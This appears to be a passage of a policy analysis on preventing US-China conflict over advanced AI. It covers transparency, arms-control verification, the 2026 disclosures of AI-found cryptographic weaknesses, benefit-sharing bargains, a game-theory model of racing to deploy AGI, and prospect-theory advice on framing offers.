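American decision-makers may not agree on these payoffs either. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how Washington should respond if China might reach human-level AI first. Their beliefs about how much the first country would gain, and for how long, influenced how seriously they took options that would help American AI but weaken crisis stability. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to act against Chinese progress.

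## Deciding what to reveal and how to verify it

Officials' beliefs about a rival's AI depend partly on what the rival lets them see. A government can give evidence of its intentions (what it means to do with its AI), its capabilities (what its AI can do) or its compliance (whether it is keeping an agreement). Diplomats call all three transparency, but each addresses a different cause of war, and openness about capabilities can make war more likely.

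Evidence of intentions helps when a rival has mistaken a restrained state for an aggressive one. Patell and Guest point out that if this mistake were the only danger, complete information about both sides' motives and capabilities would prevent the conflict. Such information would not be enough if even a restrained state would later have reason to break a promise, or if its next government might have different aims.

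Evidence of capabilities addresses the problem of private information. If both governments can see who would win, the weaker side has a reason to settle. But a declining state fears what will happen later, and evidence of its rival's capabilities may confirm that fear.

In the bargaining example, after some reassurance, the declining state saw a 0.7 chance that AI could bring a decisive advantage, a 0.7 chance that the rising state would then obtain it, and a 0.4 chance that the rising state would exploit it. The combined chance was about 0.2, so the declining state preferred to wait. If the rising state then opens its laboratories to build trust, and the visitors become certain that it will get the advantage if anyone can, the combined chance rises to 0.28. Waiting is now worth only about 3.8 to the declining state, while war is still worth 4, so it attacks. To prevent this, the rising state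 would have to bring the estimated chance of exploitation below about 0.32 before letting anyone in.

If the visit had shown that the lead was small, it would have made peace safer. A state with a small lead therefore gains by showing it, so a rival may reasonably take silence as a sign of a large lead, which is a problem for states that prefer to keep quiet.

Evidence of compliance addresses the commitment problem. As Katzke and Futerman explain, verification lets the other side see cheating and respond, though it does not in itself make cheating less attractive. This works only if the other side discovers a secret project before it has produced a decisive strategic advantage, while there is still time to respond.

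### When inspection helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states sign so few arms agreements even though weapons are expensive. As Katzke and Futerman recount their argument, inspectors must see enough to be sure the other side is complying, but what they see may also help their own government defeat that side. For example, checking that an army lacks one kind of weapon can reveal which weapons it has. If detecting cheating takes more access than the two states can safely allow, they will not sign, even though both would rather stop arming.

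The trade-off is especially awkward for a state that fears a preventive attack. An inspector who toured a data centre to find out what it was training would also learn where the power came in, who ran the building and how they protected its networks, all of which would be useful to a saboteur.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is unusually ill-suited to arms control. Inspectors have to look closely at a technology if outsiders can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and a close look exposes a great deal else if the technology runs through the whole economy and the armed forces. Nuclear energy causes both problems to a lesser degree than AI, because it needs distinctive facilities and an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Software that manages a company's supply chain could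 also help to coordinate a drone swarm, and finding out what a model is for might mean seeing its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems a "dead zone" for arms control.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, but not for a project to build superintelligence. Writing in December 2024, they expected such a project to need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. Until it succeeded, no part of the economy would depend on it. If its owners kept its computers separate from those running military AI, inspectors would learn little about anything else. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power.

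They also argue that verification could work even if it is far from perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

That result depends on the low payoff for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman chose because they think a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the winning country. A government that valued racing alone at 9 would hold back only if it was more than 50 percent confident in its rival, and one that valued it above 10 would race whatever the inspectors reported. Better inspection therefore helps only governments that already place a low value on winning the race.

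Vaynman and Volpe want governments to stop trying to limit AI itself and instead make its military uses recognisable. Government decisions have made military uses of a technology recognisable before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while their space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

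One proposal for AI is a "cartel" of leading states and companies. It could require military systems to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinct chips or isolated networks, or reach decisions in a way that people could audit. Countries outside the group would have to follow the same rules to obtain advanced military AI from its members. Companies might join to win defence contracts or for fear of losing customers. The American chemical industry similarly faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it were excluded from markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

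A watermark identifies only the systems a government chooses to declare, so the cartel would still need a way to find undeclared military systems. Vaynman and Volpe also say that their scheme works only if secret leads are short and small and the first country to reach human-level AI gains no massive advantage. A preventive attack is unlikely under those conditions anyway. The standards might keep a commander from mistaking one kind of drone for another in a crisis over Taiwan, but they would do little to reassure a government that feared permanent subjugation.

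### Is a slow race or a fast one more dangerous?

If inspection is this difficult, governments may spend years unsure of what their rivals have. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps calls this uncertainty the main danger in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She argues that governments that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst and make similar preparations, until each fears what will happen if it waits. She points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

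Kreps concludes faster development could be safer because it would shorten this period. She assumes the main governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar evidence. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the same volume, sees the speed itself as the threat. Companies already cut corners to keep up with competitors. He writes that they sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, whereas external testing now takes between a few days and a few weeks. He expects armed forces to come under the same pressure as they automate. This could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people can understand what is happening and stop it. The Cold War became more stable only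 after long work on doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, but AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

Brundage's argument is stronger, because Kreps's case depends more on openness than on speed. A fast race ends the uncertainty only if rivals can see the progress, and a government with a large lead has reasons to hide it. If rivals can see it, speed makes the commitment problem worse, since Powell found that war is most likely when power shifts quickly. Kreps's remedy would work best if the two countries advanced together. She also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long time for misunderstandings. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 fit his timetable much better than hers.

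Governments can reduce uncertainty without speeding up AI development. Kreps recommends publishing evaluations, and Brundage suggests that countries warn each other before major model releases, arrange visits between laboratories, and do joint research on safety.

### What inspectors can check

Brundage would build verification on computing power, because advanced AI depends on specialised chips that few companies can make. American firms such as Nvidia produce most of these chips with partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The data centres that use them are large and need a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore already make informed estimates of their rivals' computing power, and stricter export enforcement and reporting rules would improve those estimates.

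Counting and locating chips may not show which country benefits from them, because a company can use a data centre in another country. As China makes more of its own chips, inspectors may also have to follow two supply chains that use different technology, and methods developed for one may not work on the other.

A chip count also does not show what the chips are doing. To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model at intervals, along with its training data. They could then pick an interval at random, rerun the training from the copy at its start, and check whether this produces the next saved copy. But this would give inspectors access to the model and its data, which are the secrets Vaynman and Volpe expect states to protect.

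Brundage therefore wants audits that can detect a breach while revealing little else. In September 2025 he said that checking how chips are used was difficult but not necessarily infeasible, and he thought auditing research would have to speed up significantly before it could support an international agreement. A government negotiating in late 2026 could reasonably base an agreement on chip counts, but it should fund work on detailed training checks now and add them later.

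Nobody has found a way to show that a state has no secret AI system. Even if inspectors found nothing suspicious at any declared site, they would still not know about undeclared ones. The best indirect approach is to account for nearly all advanced chips, so that a hidden project would have few to work with. Better algorithms weaken this approach because they let a developer achieve the same result with fewer chips. So does theft, because a state that steals a finished model does not have to train it. Brundage cites a RAND study that found leading companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers.

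Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, so that anyone cheating would have to evade several methods at once. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think verification would be too hard technically even for willing governments. They disagree partly because Katzke and Futerman have in mind enormous new data centres, which are hard to hide, while Vaynman and Volpe have in mind the abilities of models inside existing ones, which are hard to establish even with the owner's help.

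### The cryptography findings of 2026

American AI companies had to decide what to reveal when their models began finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and military communications private. At first they published their findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, but the AES result was a subtler gain in speed that only experts could assess.

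The companies handled later discoveries differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which it had published openly, were not about these weaknesses.

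*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Google did the same to a lesser extent. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

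On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move to the newer standards faster. In its notice, the agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, 2026), but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that British and Australian agencies also called for a faster switch.

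China's state broadcaster relayed the American warning (CGTN, *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*, 2026). Chinese officials had been watching American models closely for months. In September Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). He did not allege that anyone had used them against China. In November the foreign ministry called for new international rules, made under the United Nations, on AI's cybersecurity risks (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

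Beijing could reasonably infer from the December announcements that Washington had known for some time about weaknesses in codes still in use, and that the models on public sale are a poor guide to what American companies have. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This undermines Kreps's assumption that rivals can follow progress from published evidence. The fact that private companies made the discoveries is also unlikely to reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, another AI developer, as an extension of American state power.

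The warning is some evidence of restraint, because a government that cared only about reading other countries' secrets would have kept quiet. By urging everyone to replace the weak codes, Washington made the discovery less useful to its own spies, so the warning was a costly signal. It was a weak one, though, because the United States had to protect its own networks anyway and feared that China would obtain the same methods. Switching codes takes time and does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

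China is still choosing its own new encryption standards. In September it published 119 proposals for researchers to test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). If Beijing insists on using its own standards, its systems could stay exposed longer than American ones. The testing also gives Beijing a reason not to panic, because Chinese AI models helped researchers find 63 weaknesses in the proposals, 25 of them critical. The proposals were experimental rather than widely used, so the results do not show that China could match the American discoveries, but they do suggest it has some ability in this field.

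Beijing cannot check the most reassuring claim, that the companies have not broken encryption. Washington could prove that it can read a code by decrypting a message Beijing had chosen, without explaining its method, but it has no similar way to prove that it can't. Publishing the methods would let outsiders judge how serious the weaknesses are, but would also show them how to attack. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore arises even though the two countries have no agreement to verify. The case also supports Vaynman and Volpe. The weaknesses emerged when companies tested models they were preparing to release, so an inspector looking for a secret code-breaking project would have found an ordinary commercial laboratory.

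Washington could still have given Beijing some reassurance without giving it a working attack. It could have warned Chinese officials shortly before the public announcement, perhaps through a channel for AI incidents, and told them which systems to replace first. But a list of priorities would still help China's code-breakers decide where to look. The case for such notice is strongest once American networks have switched, because the information would then be less useful against the United States.

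The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit what commercial users can do, according to the Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. There is a good case for them, since Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. But if the research requires clearances, foreign governments will see even less of it. Beijing would then have to rely more on espionage to learn whether the companies had stopped short of breaking the codes, and Washington could easily mistake that espionage for preparation to exploit weaknesses in the encryption.

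## Sharing the benefits of AI so that waiting pays

A declining state may believe that its rival will leave it alone and still expect to end up poorer and weaker. Benefit-sharing addresses that expectation by giving the declining state a lasting share of the wealth, access or capability that advanced AI brings. In rationalist theory, this serves only to make peace worth more compared with war now. The recipient does not have to be grateful or friendly, as long as it expects to do better by waiting than by attacking.

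Most writing on sharing the benefits of AI concerns poorer countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) also considers rivals. It suggests that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might offer competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would be safe. The paper expects sharing with rivals to be politically harder and less secure than sharing with anyone else. The prospect of sharing might also help before then, because a state that expects part of the benefits has less reason to enter a dangerous race that it will probably lose.

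### How large a share would be enough

In the bargaining example, a fully trusted guarantee of 0.4 a year was worth as much to the declining state as war. Now suppose it only partly trusts the guarantee. Let *g* be the yearly share and *k* the probability, in the declining state's eyes, that its rival will keep paying once it is stronger. The declining state gets *g* this year. If the rival keeps its promise, the payments from next year on are worth 10*g*. If the rival breaks it, the declining state can expect only 1, the value of fighting after its decline. It will wait if

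*g* + 0.9 × (10*gk* + 1 − *k*) ≥ 4.

| Chance that the rising state keeps its promise (*k*) | Smallest share that prevents an attack (*g*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | about 0.51 |
| 0.5 | about 0.65 |

A larger offer can therefore make up for some distrust, but only up to a point. War is worth 4 to the rising state, and if it actually shared more than 0.6 every year, it would keep less than 4. A share of 0.6 is just enough to satisfy the other state when *k* is about 0.56. If *k* is lower, no share satisfies both states.

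An honest rising state would rather fight than give up more than 0.6, but one that meant to cheat could promise 0.7 or 0.9 because it would hand over that share only once. An offer above 0.6 should therefore make the declining state more suspicious, so a government that nobody trusts can't solve the problem by offering more.

Sharing more in the first year helps a little. If the rising state hands over the whole unit that year and the agreed share afterwards, the minimum level of trust falls from 0.56 to about 0.51. It helps more if the recipient would keep something useful after a breach. If the shared goods left it with 2 instead of 1, the necessary share at even odds would fall from 0.65 to about 0.56, which the rising state could accept. An adviser should therefore ask what the recipient would still have if deliveries stopped.

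### What a government could share

Dennis and colleagues describe three broad options for sharing: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and money. They discuss the risks of each but do not rank the options for use with a military rival. The table is an attempt to rank them, and it also includes published research and joint projects.

| Benefit | Added military power (1 = least) | Ease of withdrawal (1 = easiest) |
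|---|---|---|
| Published medical and scientific results | 1. Little, if the publisher leaves out research useful for weapons | 5. Nobody can unpublish them, though the owner can withhold later ones |
| A share of revenue | 2. Money buys weapons, but slowly | 3. The giver can stop future payments but not recover past ones |
| Access to models on the provider's servers | 3. Useful for research and hacking, but the provider can monitor and block uses | 1. The provider can end it at once |
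| Computing power | 4. The recipient could train its own models | 2. Immediate for rented computing; very hard for chips already delivered |
| A stake in a joint project | 5. Partners learn how to build the most capable systems | 4. The others can expel a partner, but it keeps what its scientists learned |

Published results are the safest benefit to share, and the recipient can rely on keeping them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, note that Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, invented by one of its engineers in 1959, without paying royalties. The Chamberlen family of surgeons, by contrast, hid their obstetric forceps from competitors for more than three generations. A published cure would be like the seat belt, because Washington could not later take it away from Chinese patients. But it would do little to reassure a government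 that feared military domination.

Access to models has the opposite drawback, because a provider can close an account at any time. Opening access would still have been a substantial concession in January 2025, when, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might come to depend on foreign AI for its economy and public services and then be threatened with losing it. Releasing a model's weights would remove that threat, because nobody can recall them, but it would also remove any control over their use.

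Sharing revenue is more promising if the recipient gets a percentage rather than a fixed sum, which faces the power-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Dennis and colleagues discuss an international fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. Its payments would grow with the companies. Washington could still freeze the payments, but would have to do so openly.

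A joint project would offer the most benefit but be the hardest to arrange. Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research with the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled atomic energy. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on those plans, and Rendall and colleagues expect similar obstacles for AI. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which might succeed even if everything else failed. Such research would make whoever first deployed superintelligence more likely to know how to control it.

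### Promising before anyone has won

The United States and China can agree on sharing more easily while neither knows which of them will have to share, because a side that had already won would have no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that each country could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. They argue that each would value a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of having everything. That is plausible, because the first fifth would meet a country's most important needs.

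Agreeing early makes a bargain easier to reach but no easier to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that the two countries could "in principle" make the agreement binding. The agreement's main advantage is that it is reciprocal. Each government insures itself against losing and can tell its public that the other has accepted the same terms.

An older proposal applied this idea to companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2019) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any profits so large that no firm could earn them without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The clause would cost firms nothing unless those breakthroughs came, so they might accept it while the money was hypothetical. It was meant to benefit humanity broadly, not to keep peace between great powers.

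OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, capping its shareholders' returns and assigning anything above the cap to a non-profit organisation. Dennis and colleagues report that by January 2025 the press was saying the company planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investors. No other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to give away profits above a threshold. The promise became harder to keep as the profits became more likely, which is the commitment problem on a small scale. Dennis and colleagues therefore think firms are more likely to keep such promises if they make them legally binding from the start. That remedy depends on courts, and no court can enforce promises between two rival superpowers.

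### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a different reason for sharing the prize. It uses real-options theory, a approach from financial economics that treats an irreversible investment as something an investor can make now or later. When the outcome is very uncertain, waiting is valuable because the investor can avoid an expensive mistake. Tan asks whether waiting is still valuable when a mistake would ruin everyone, including those who waited.

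Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. If it works safely it is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. The chance that it is safe, *π*, rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of *D*. The player who comes second receives a share *S* of the prize. Their payoffs are:

- First to deploy: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

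The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Each player wants to go first once *V* exceeds *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however bad the disaster would be.

This example uses invented values of 1 for *I*, 0.8 for *π* and 20 for *D*, and assumes the winner takes everything. If *V* is 3, the first player can expect to lose 2.6 and the second to lose 4, so both rush to deploy something that leaves each of them worse off than if nobody had deployed it. The rush begins when *V* reaches 1.25, but the player who deploys is worse off than if nobody had until *V* reaches 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 11.25 but doesn't change the lower one, so a worse danger widens the region without deterring either player from rushing.

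Under nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from striking can expect to survive, but in Tan's race waiting gives no protection. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. A government that trusted its own safety work more than its rival's would hurry even more after such a disaster, because it would be more afraid of letting the rival go first.

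Sharing the prize removes the rush because it makes coming second tolerable. The share that closes the suicide region is

*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*].

With the values above, the necessary share is about 0.44. Neither player then deploys until *V* reaches 11.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two of them together. As the possible disaster gets worse, the necessary share rises towards one half. With an equal split, neither player gains by going first. Tan proposes sharing the benefits through a treaty version of the windfall clause.

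The paper also warns that inspections can speed up the race near its end, even though they slow it early on. While monitoring shows that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can slow down and work on safety. But if it shows that the leader is almost ready, the player behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan proposes combining inspections with prize-sharing. In practice, the two governments should agree on the shares before inspectors can report that either of them is close to AGI.

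### What the model leaves out for states

Tan calls the players "sovereign agents", but the model builds on work about competition between firms in research and development, and its players can only deploy or wait. A government that is losing can also sabotage its rival or go to war, so a share large enough to stop the leader from hurrying might not be enough to stop the other side from attacking. The bargaining example deals with that second problem, so its share measures something different from the share in Tan's model.

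Tan also assumes that the winner will share the benefits as promised. If a government would honour the 0.44 share itself but sees only an even chance that its rival would, deployment becomes attractive to it when *V* reaches 3.75 instead of 11.25, and most of the suicide region returns. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a player would lose by deploying AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal twice *D*, which Tan admits is impossible for a truly global catastrophe, and the scheme would need a regulator with authority over both players.

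Tan's result depends less on real-options theory than the paper's framing suggests. Tan acknowledges that the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and do not depend on how the value of AGI fluctuates beforehand. The result depends much more on the assumption that one player's caution cannot make the other cautious. In an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint is stable when the danger from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since states in the RAND model choose before a race begins and states in Tan's model are already in one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also models rival superpowers and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence need not conflict with a state's self-interest.

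For states, then, Tan's formula is a poor guide to the exact share, but its more general point applies to governments as well as firms. Fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow the two sides down if each still expects to lose everything by coming second.

### When shared benefits become power

A rival can turn many of these benefits into military strength, and even money can buy chips or missiles. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology intensifies a race, because a state that was too far behind to compete now has a chance of winning. A state that expects to be paid for stopping could also expand its AI programme so that it can charge more. The dispute over American chip sales to China is partly about such risks.

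In the bargaining example, the effect of sharing depends on when it adds strength. Suppose shared chips raise the declining state's chance of winning a war this year from 0.5 to 0.6. War is then worth 5 to it, and the smallest trusted guarantee that would keep the peace rises from 0.4 to 0.5 a year. But strength that arrives later, or is useful only for defence, makes waiting more attractive because it improves what the declining state can expect after a broken promise. Sharing is therefore reassuring partly because it adds some power.

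This favours sharing benefits such as tools for finding and repairing weaknesses in a country's own networks, or for detecting epidemics. A tool that finds flaws can also help an attacker, but rivals do share security information when both gain from it. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellites from colliding.

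Washington could begin with published medical research, joint safety work and closely monitored access to models for civilian use. If it shared computing power, it could do so by renting out chips that stayed in a third country. It should be much slower to hand over model weights or large numbers of advanced chips, because it could not take them back.

### Who would make the winner pay?

Enforcement is the most serious difficulty, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that international promises often lack it. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income, and that target is far smaller than the shares in the bargaining example.

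The best reply is that AI might make the necessary share much smaller. Suppose AI makes the yearly unit ten times as large from next year, and any war would prevent this growth. If the declining state trusted that it would be paid, a share of about 4.4 percent would be worth as much to it as war. If the chance of payment were only 50 percent, it would need about 7.7 percent. The rising state would have far less to gain by cheating, relative to its wealth, and could afford to be generous.

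This reply assumes that the winner of a war could not expect to inherit the boom, and that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would do nothing worse than stop sharing. If the first assumption fails, war becomes more valuable too, and the declining state would want a larger share to keep the peace. If the declining state instead expected a broken promise to end in subjugation, and counted that as a loss of 40, it would want about 48 percent at the same even odds. Growth makes a small share sufficient only if the declining state is already fairly confident of keeping its independence, so benefit-sharing has to accompany promises of restraint and cannot replace them.

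*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites research finding that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. A benefit-sharing treaty could therefore require regular deliveries and set a penalty for missing one. Small payments made now would also give the recipient a record of whether the other country keeps its promises, which would be useful at least until one country gained a decisive advantage.

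### Would voters accept it?

Governments that struggle to fund aid for the poorest countries would find it even harder to justify paying a military rival. Companies would also resist, since their directors have duties to shareholders. Dennis and colleagues expect states to be least willing to share AI when it matters most strategically, which is also when a rival would most need reassurance.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a moral case for sharing. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, wherever they live and whether or not they helped create them. One of their arguments rests on human rights, including the right to share in the benefits of science, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognised in 1948. They concede that this argument loses force once people's basic needs are met. It therefore supports giving medicines to the poor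 much more strongly than giving revenue to another great power's treasury. A bargain that benefited only Americans and Chinese would also not satisfy their principle.

Self-interest is likely to persuade more voters. Published medical research would help Americans as well as Chinese, and joint safety work would reduce a danger to both. A revenue share is harder to defend, but a reciprocal treaty would entitle the United States to the same share if China won. Congress could approve it before there was any money to share, so voters would not be giving up anything they already had. A later Congress could repeal the law once the money arrived, so Beijing would have reason to ask for some of the shares in advance.

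## Framing an offer so that it is not seen as a loss

A declining state that accepts a share of its rival's gains may be better off than if it had fought, but still worse off than it used to be or had hoped to be. A purely rational government would accept such an offer. According to prospect theory, a leader may instead compare the offer with the state's old position, see a loss, and gamble on war to avoid it. An adviser who accepts this theory needs to consider the offer's timing and what the other side will compare it with, as well as its terms.

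Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the idea. They had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between gambles and sure sums of money, then fitted a formula to the choices. If *x* is the change from the reference point, its value to a typical student was

- *x*^0.88 for a gain
- −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent, being below 1, produces diminishing sensitivity, and the loss coefficient, 2.25, produces loss aversion.

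### A certain loss against a gamble

Suppose the leader of a declining state can either accept a settlement and lose 30 units of national power for certain, or attack. The attack has an even chance of stopping the rival's AI programme cleanly, in which case the state loses nothing, and an even chance of leading to a loss of 64 units. The average loss from attacking is 32 units, so a leader who minimised expected losses would accept the settlement.

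The formula gives the opposite answer. A certain loss of 30 scores −44.9. A certain loss of 64 scores −87.4, and an even chance of it scores half that, −43.7. The gamble scores slightly better than the certain loss of 30, so the leader attacks.

Loss aversion has no effect on this choice, although people often describe it as what drives desperate leaders to war. Every outcome is a loss or no change, so the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is true of all such choices. The leader would attack whether the coefficient was 1 or 10. The leader gambles because of diminishing sensitivity, which makes a loss of 64 feel less than twice as bad as a loss of 30.

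The effect is also small. The leader would accept the settlement if a failed attack meant a loss of more than about 66, or if the exponent were 0.92 instead of 0.88. The full theory makes the gamble somewhat more attractive, because people also underweight middling probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of this underweighting, attacking would score −39.7, and the leader would attack unless failure meant a loss of more than about 74. Even so, the psychology changes the decision only when war and settlement are already fairly close in value.

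The terms and the odds stay the same in every row of the next table. Only the leader's reference point changes.

| Position the leader treats as normal | Accepting | Attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old position | −44.9 | −43.7 | Attack |
| 5 below the old position | −38.2 | −38.6 | Accept |
| 15 below | −24.4 | −29.1 | Accept |
| The settlement, 30 below | 0 | −15.1 | Accept |
| The worst outcome, 64 below | 22.3 | 19.4 | Accept |

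Once a leader sees the reduced position as normal, it becomes the reference point, and accepting it no longer counts as a loss. A successful attack would then be a gain of 30, worth 19.9, and a failed one a further loss of 34, worth −50.1. Without loss aversion, attacking would be worth about −1, only slightly worse than accepting, at 0. With it, the leader would attack only if failure left them less than about 42 below their original position. Loss aversion can therefore keep the peace, provided that leaders see the settlement as what they already have.

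### When to make the offer

It is best to offer terms while the loss still seems unlikely. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study would pay $23 to escape a 10 percent chance of losing $200, more than the expected loss of $20. To escape a 90 percent chance, they would pay only $155, less than the expected loss of $180. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of falling permanently behind in AI may thus make generous concessions to avoid that risk, but refuse comparable terms once it thinks defeat is nearly certain. This is a psychological reason, in addition to the practical one, to agree on shares before anybody knows who will win.

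If the loss has already happened, time may help. In the table, the leader's reference point has to move by only 5 of the 30 units before accepting becomes the better choice, though it would have to move further if war were more attractive. But Levy has pointed out that people adapt to losses much more slowly than to gains, so after a shift in power the winner soon regards the new position as its own, while the loser still feels entitled to the old one. Both then believe they are defending what is theirs, and both will take risks to do so. West Germany did not accept its post-war eastern border in a treaty with Poland until 1970, 25 years after losing the territory, and a crisis over AI may leave much less time to adapt.

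A rising state can at least avoid making the adjustment harder. Its officials can refrain from celebrating the lead or setting deadlines that force the other government to declare whether it accepts its new position. They should also avoid inflicting losses one at a time. A single loss of 30 scores −44.9, but three losses of 10 score −51.2 in total if the other country's leader gets used to each before the next arrives, because the first units of any loss hurt most. Splitting up gains makes them worth more, so three gains of 10 are better than one of 30. If Washington has to impose several restrictions, it should therefore impose them together and then stop, and it should deliver shared benefits in regular instalments.

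### How to describe the terms

An offer should begin with what the rival will keep. For example, a treaty that limits the largest training runs on both sides could open with a guarantee that China will keep its existing data centres, its models and its control over how it uses them, free from attack. It could then list the limits as the means of securing that guarantee. Presenting the treaty this way, rather than as a ceiling on Chinese AI, encourages Beijing to compare it with a war in which China could lose all of these. In the last row of the table, where the leader measures everything against the worst outcome, the settlement is a gain of 34 and much better than the gamble.

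The terms of an offer can also help keep it from being seen as a loss. In the same experiment, students typically refused a 50% chance of losing $100 unless they had an equal chance of winning about $200. Levy sees a similar problem in bargaining, since each side counts what it gives up as a loss and what it receives as a gain. If two governments exchange concessions of equal worth, both may feel cheated. They will find it easier to forgo things that neither has yet, such as AI weapons still being designed, than to give up things they already have.

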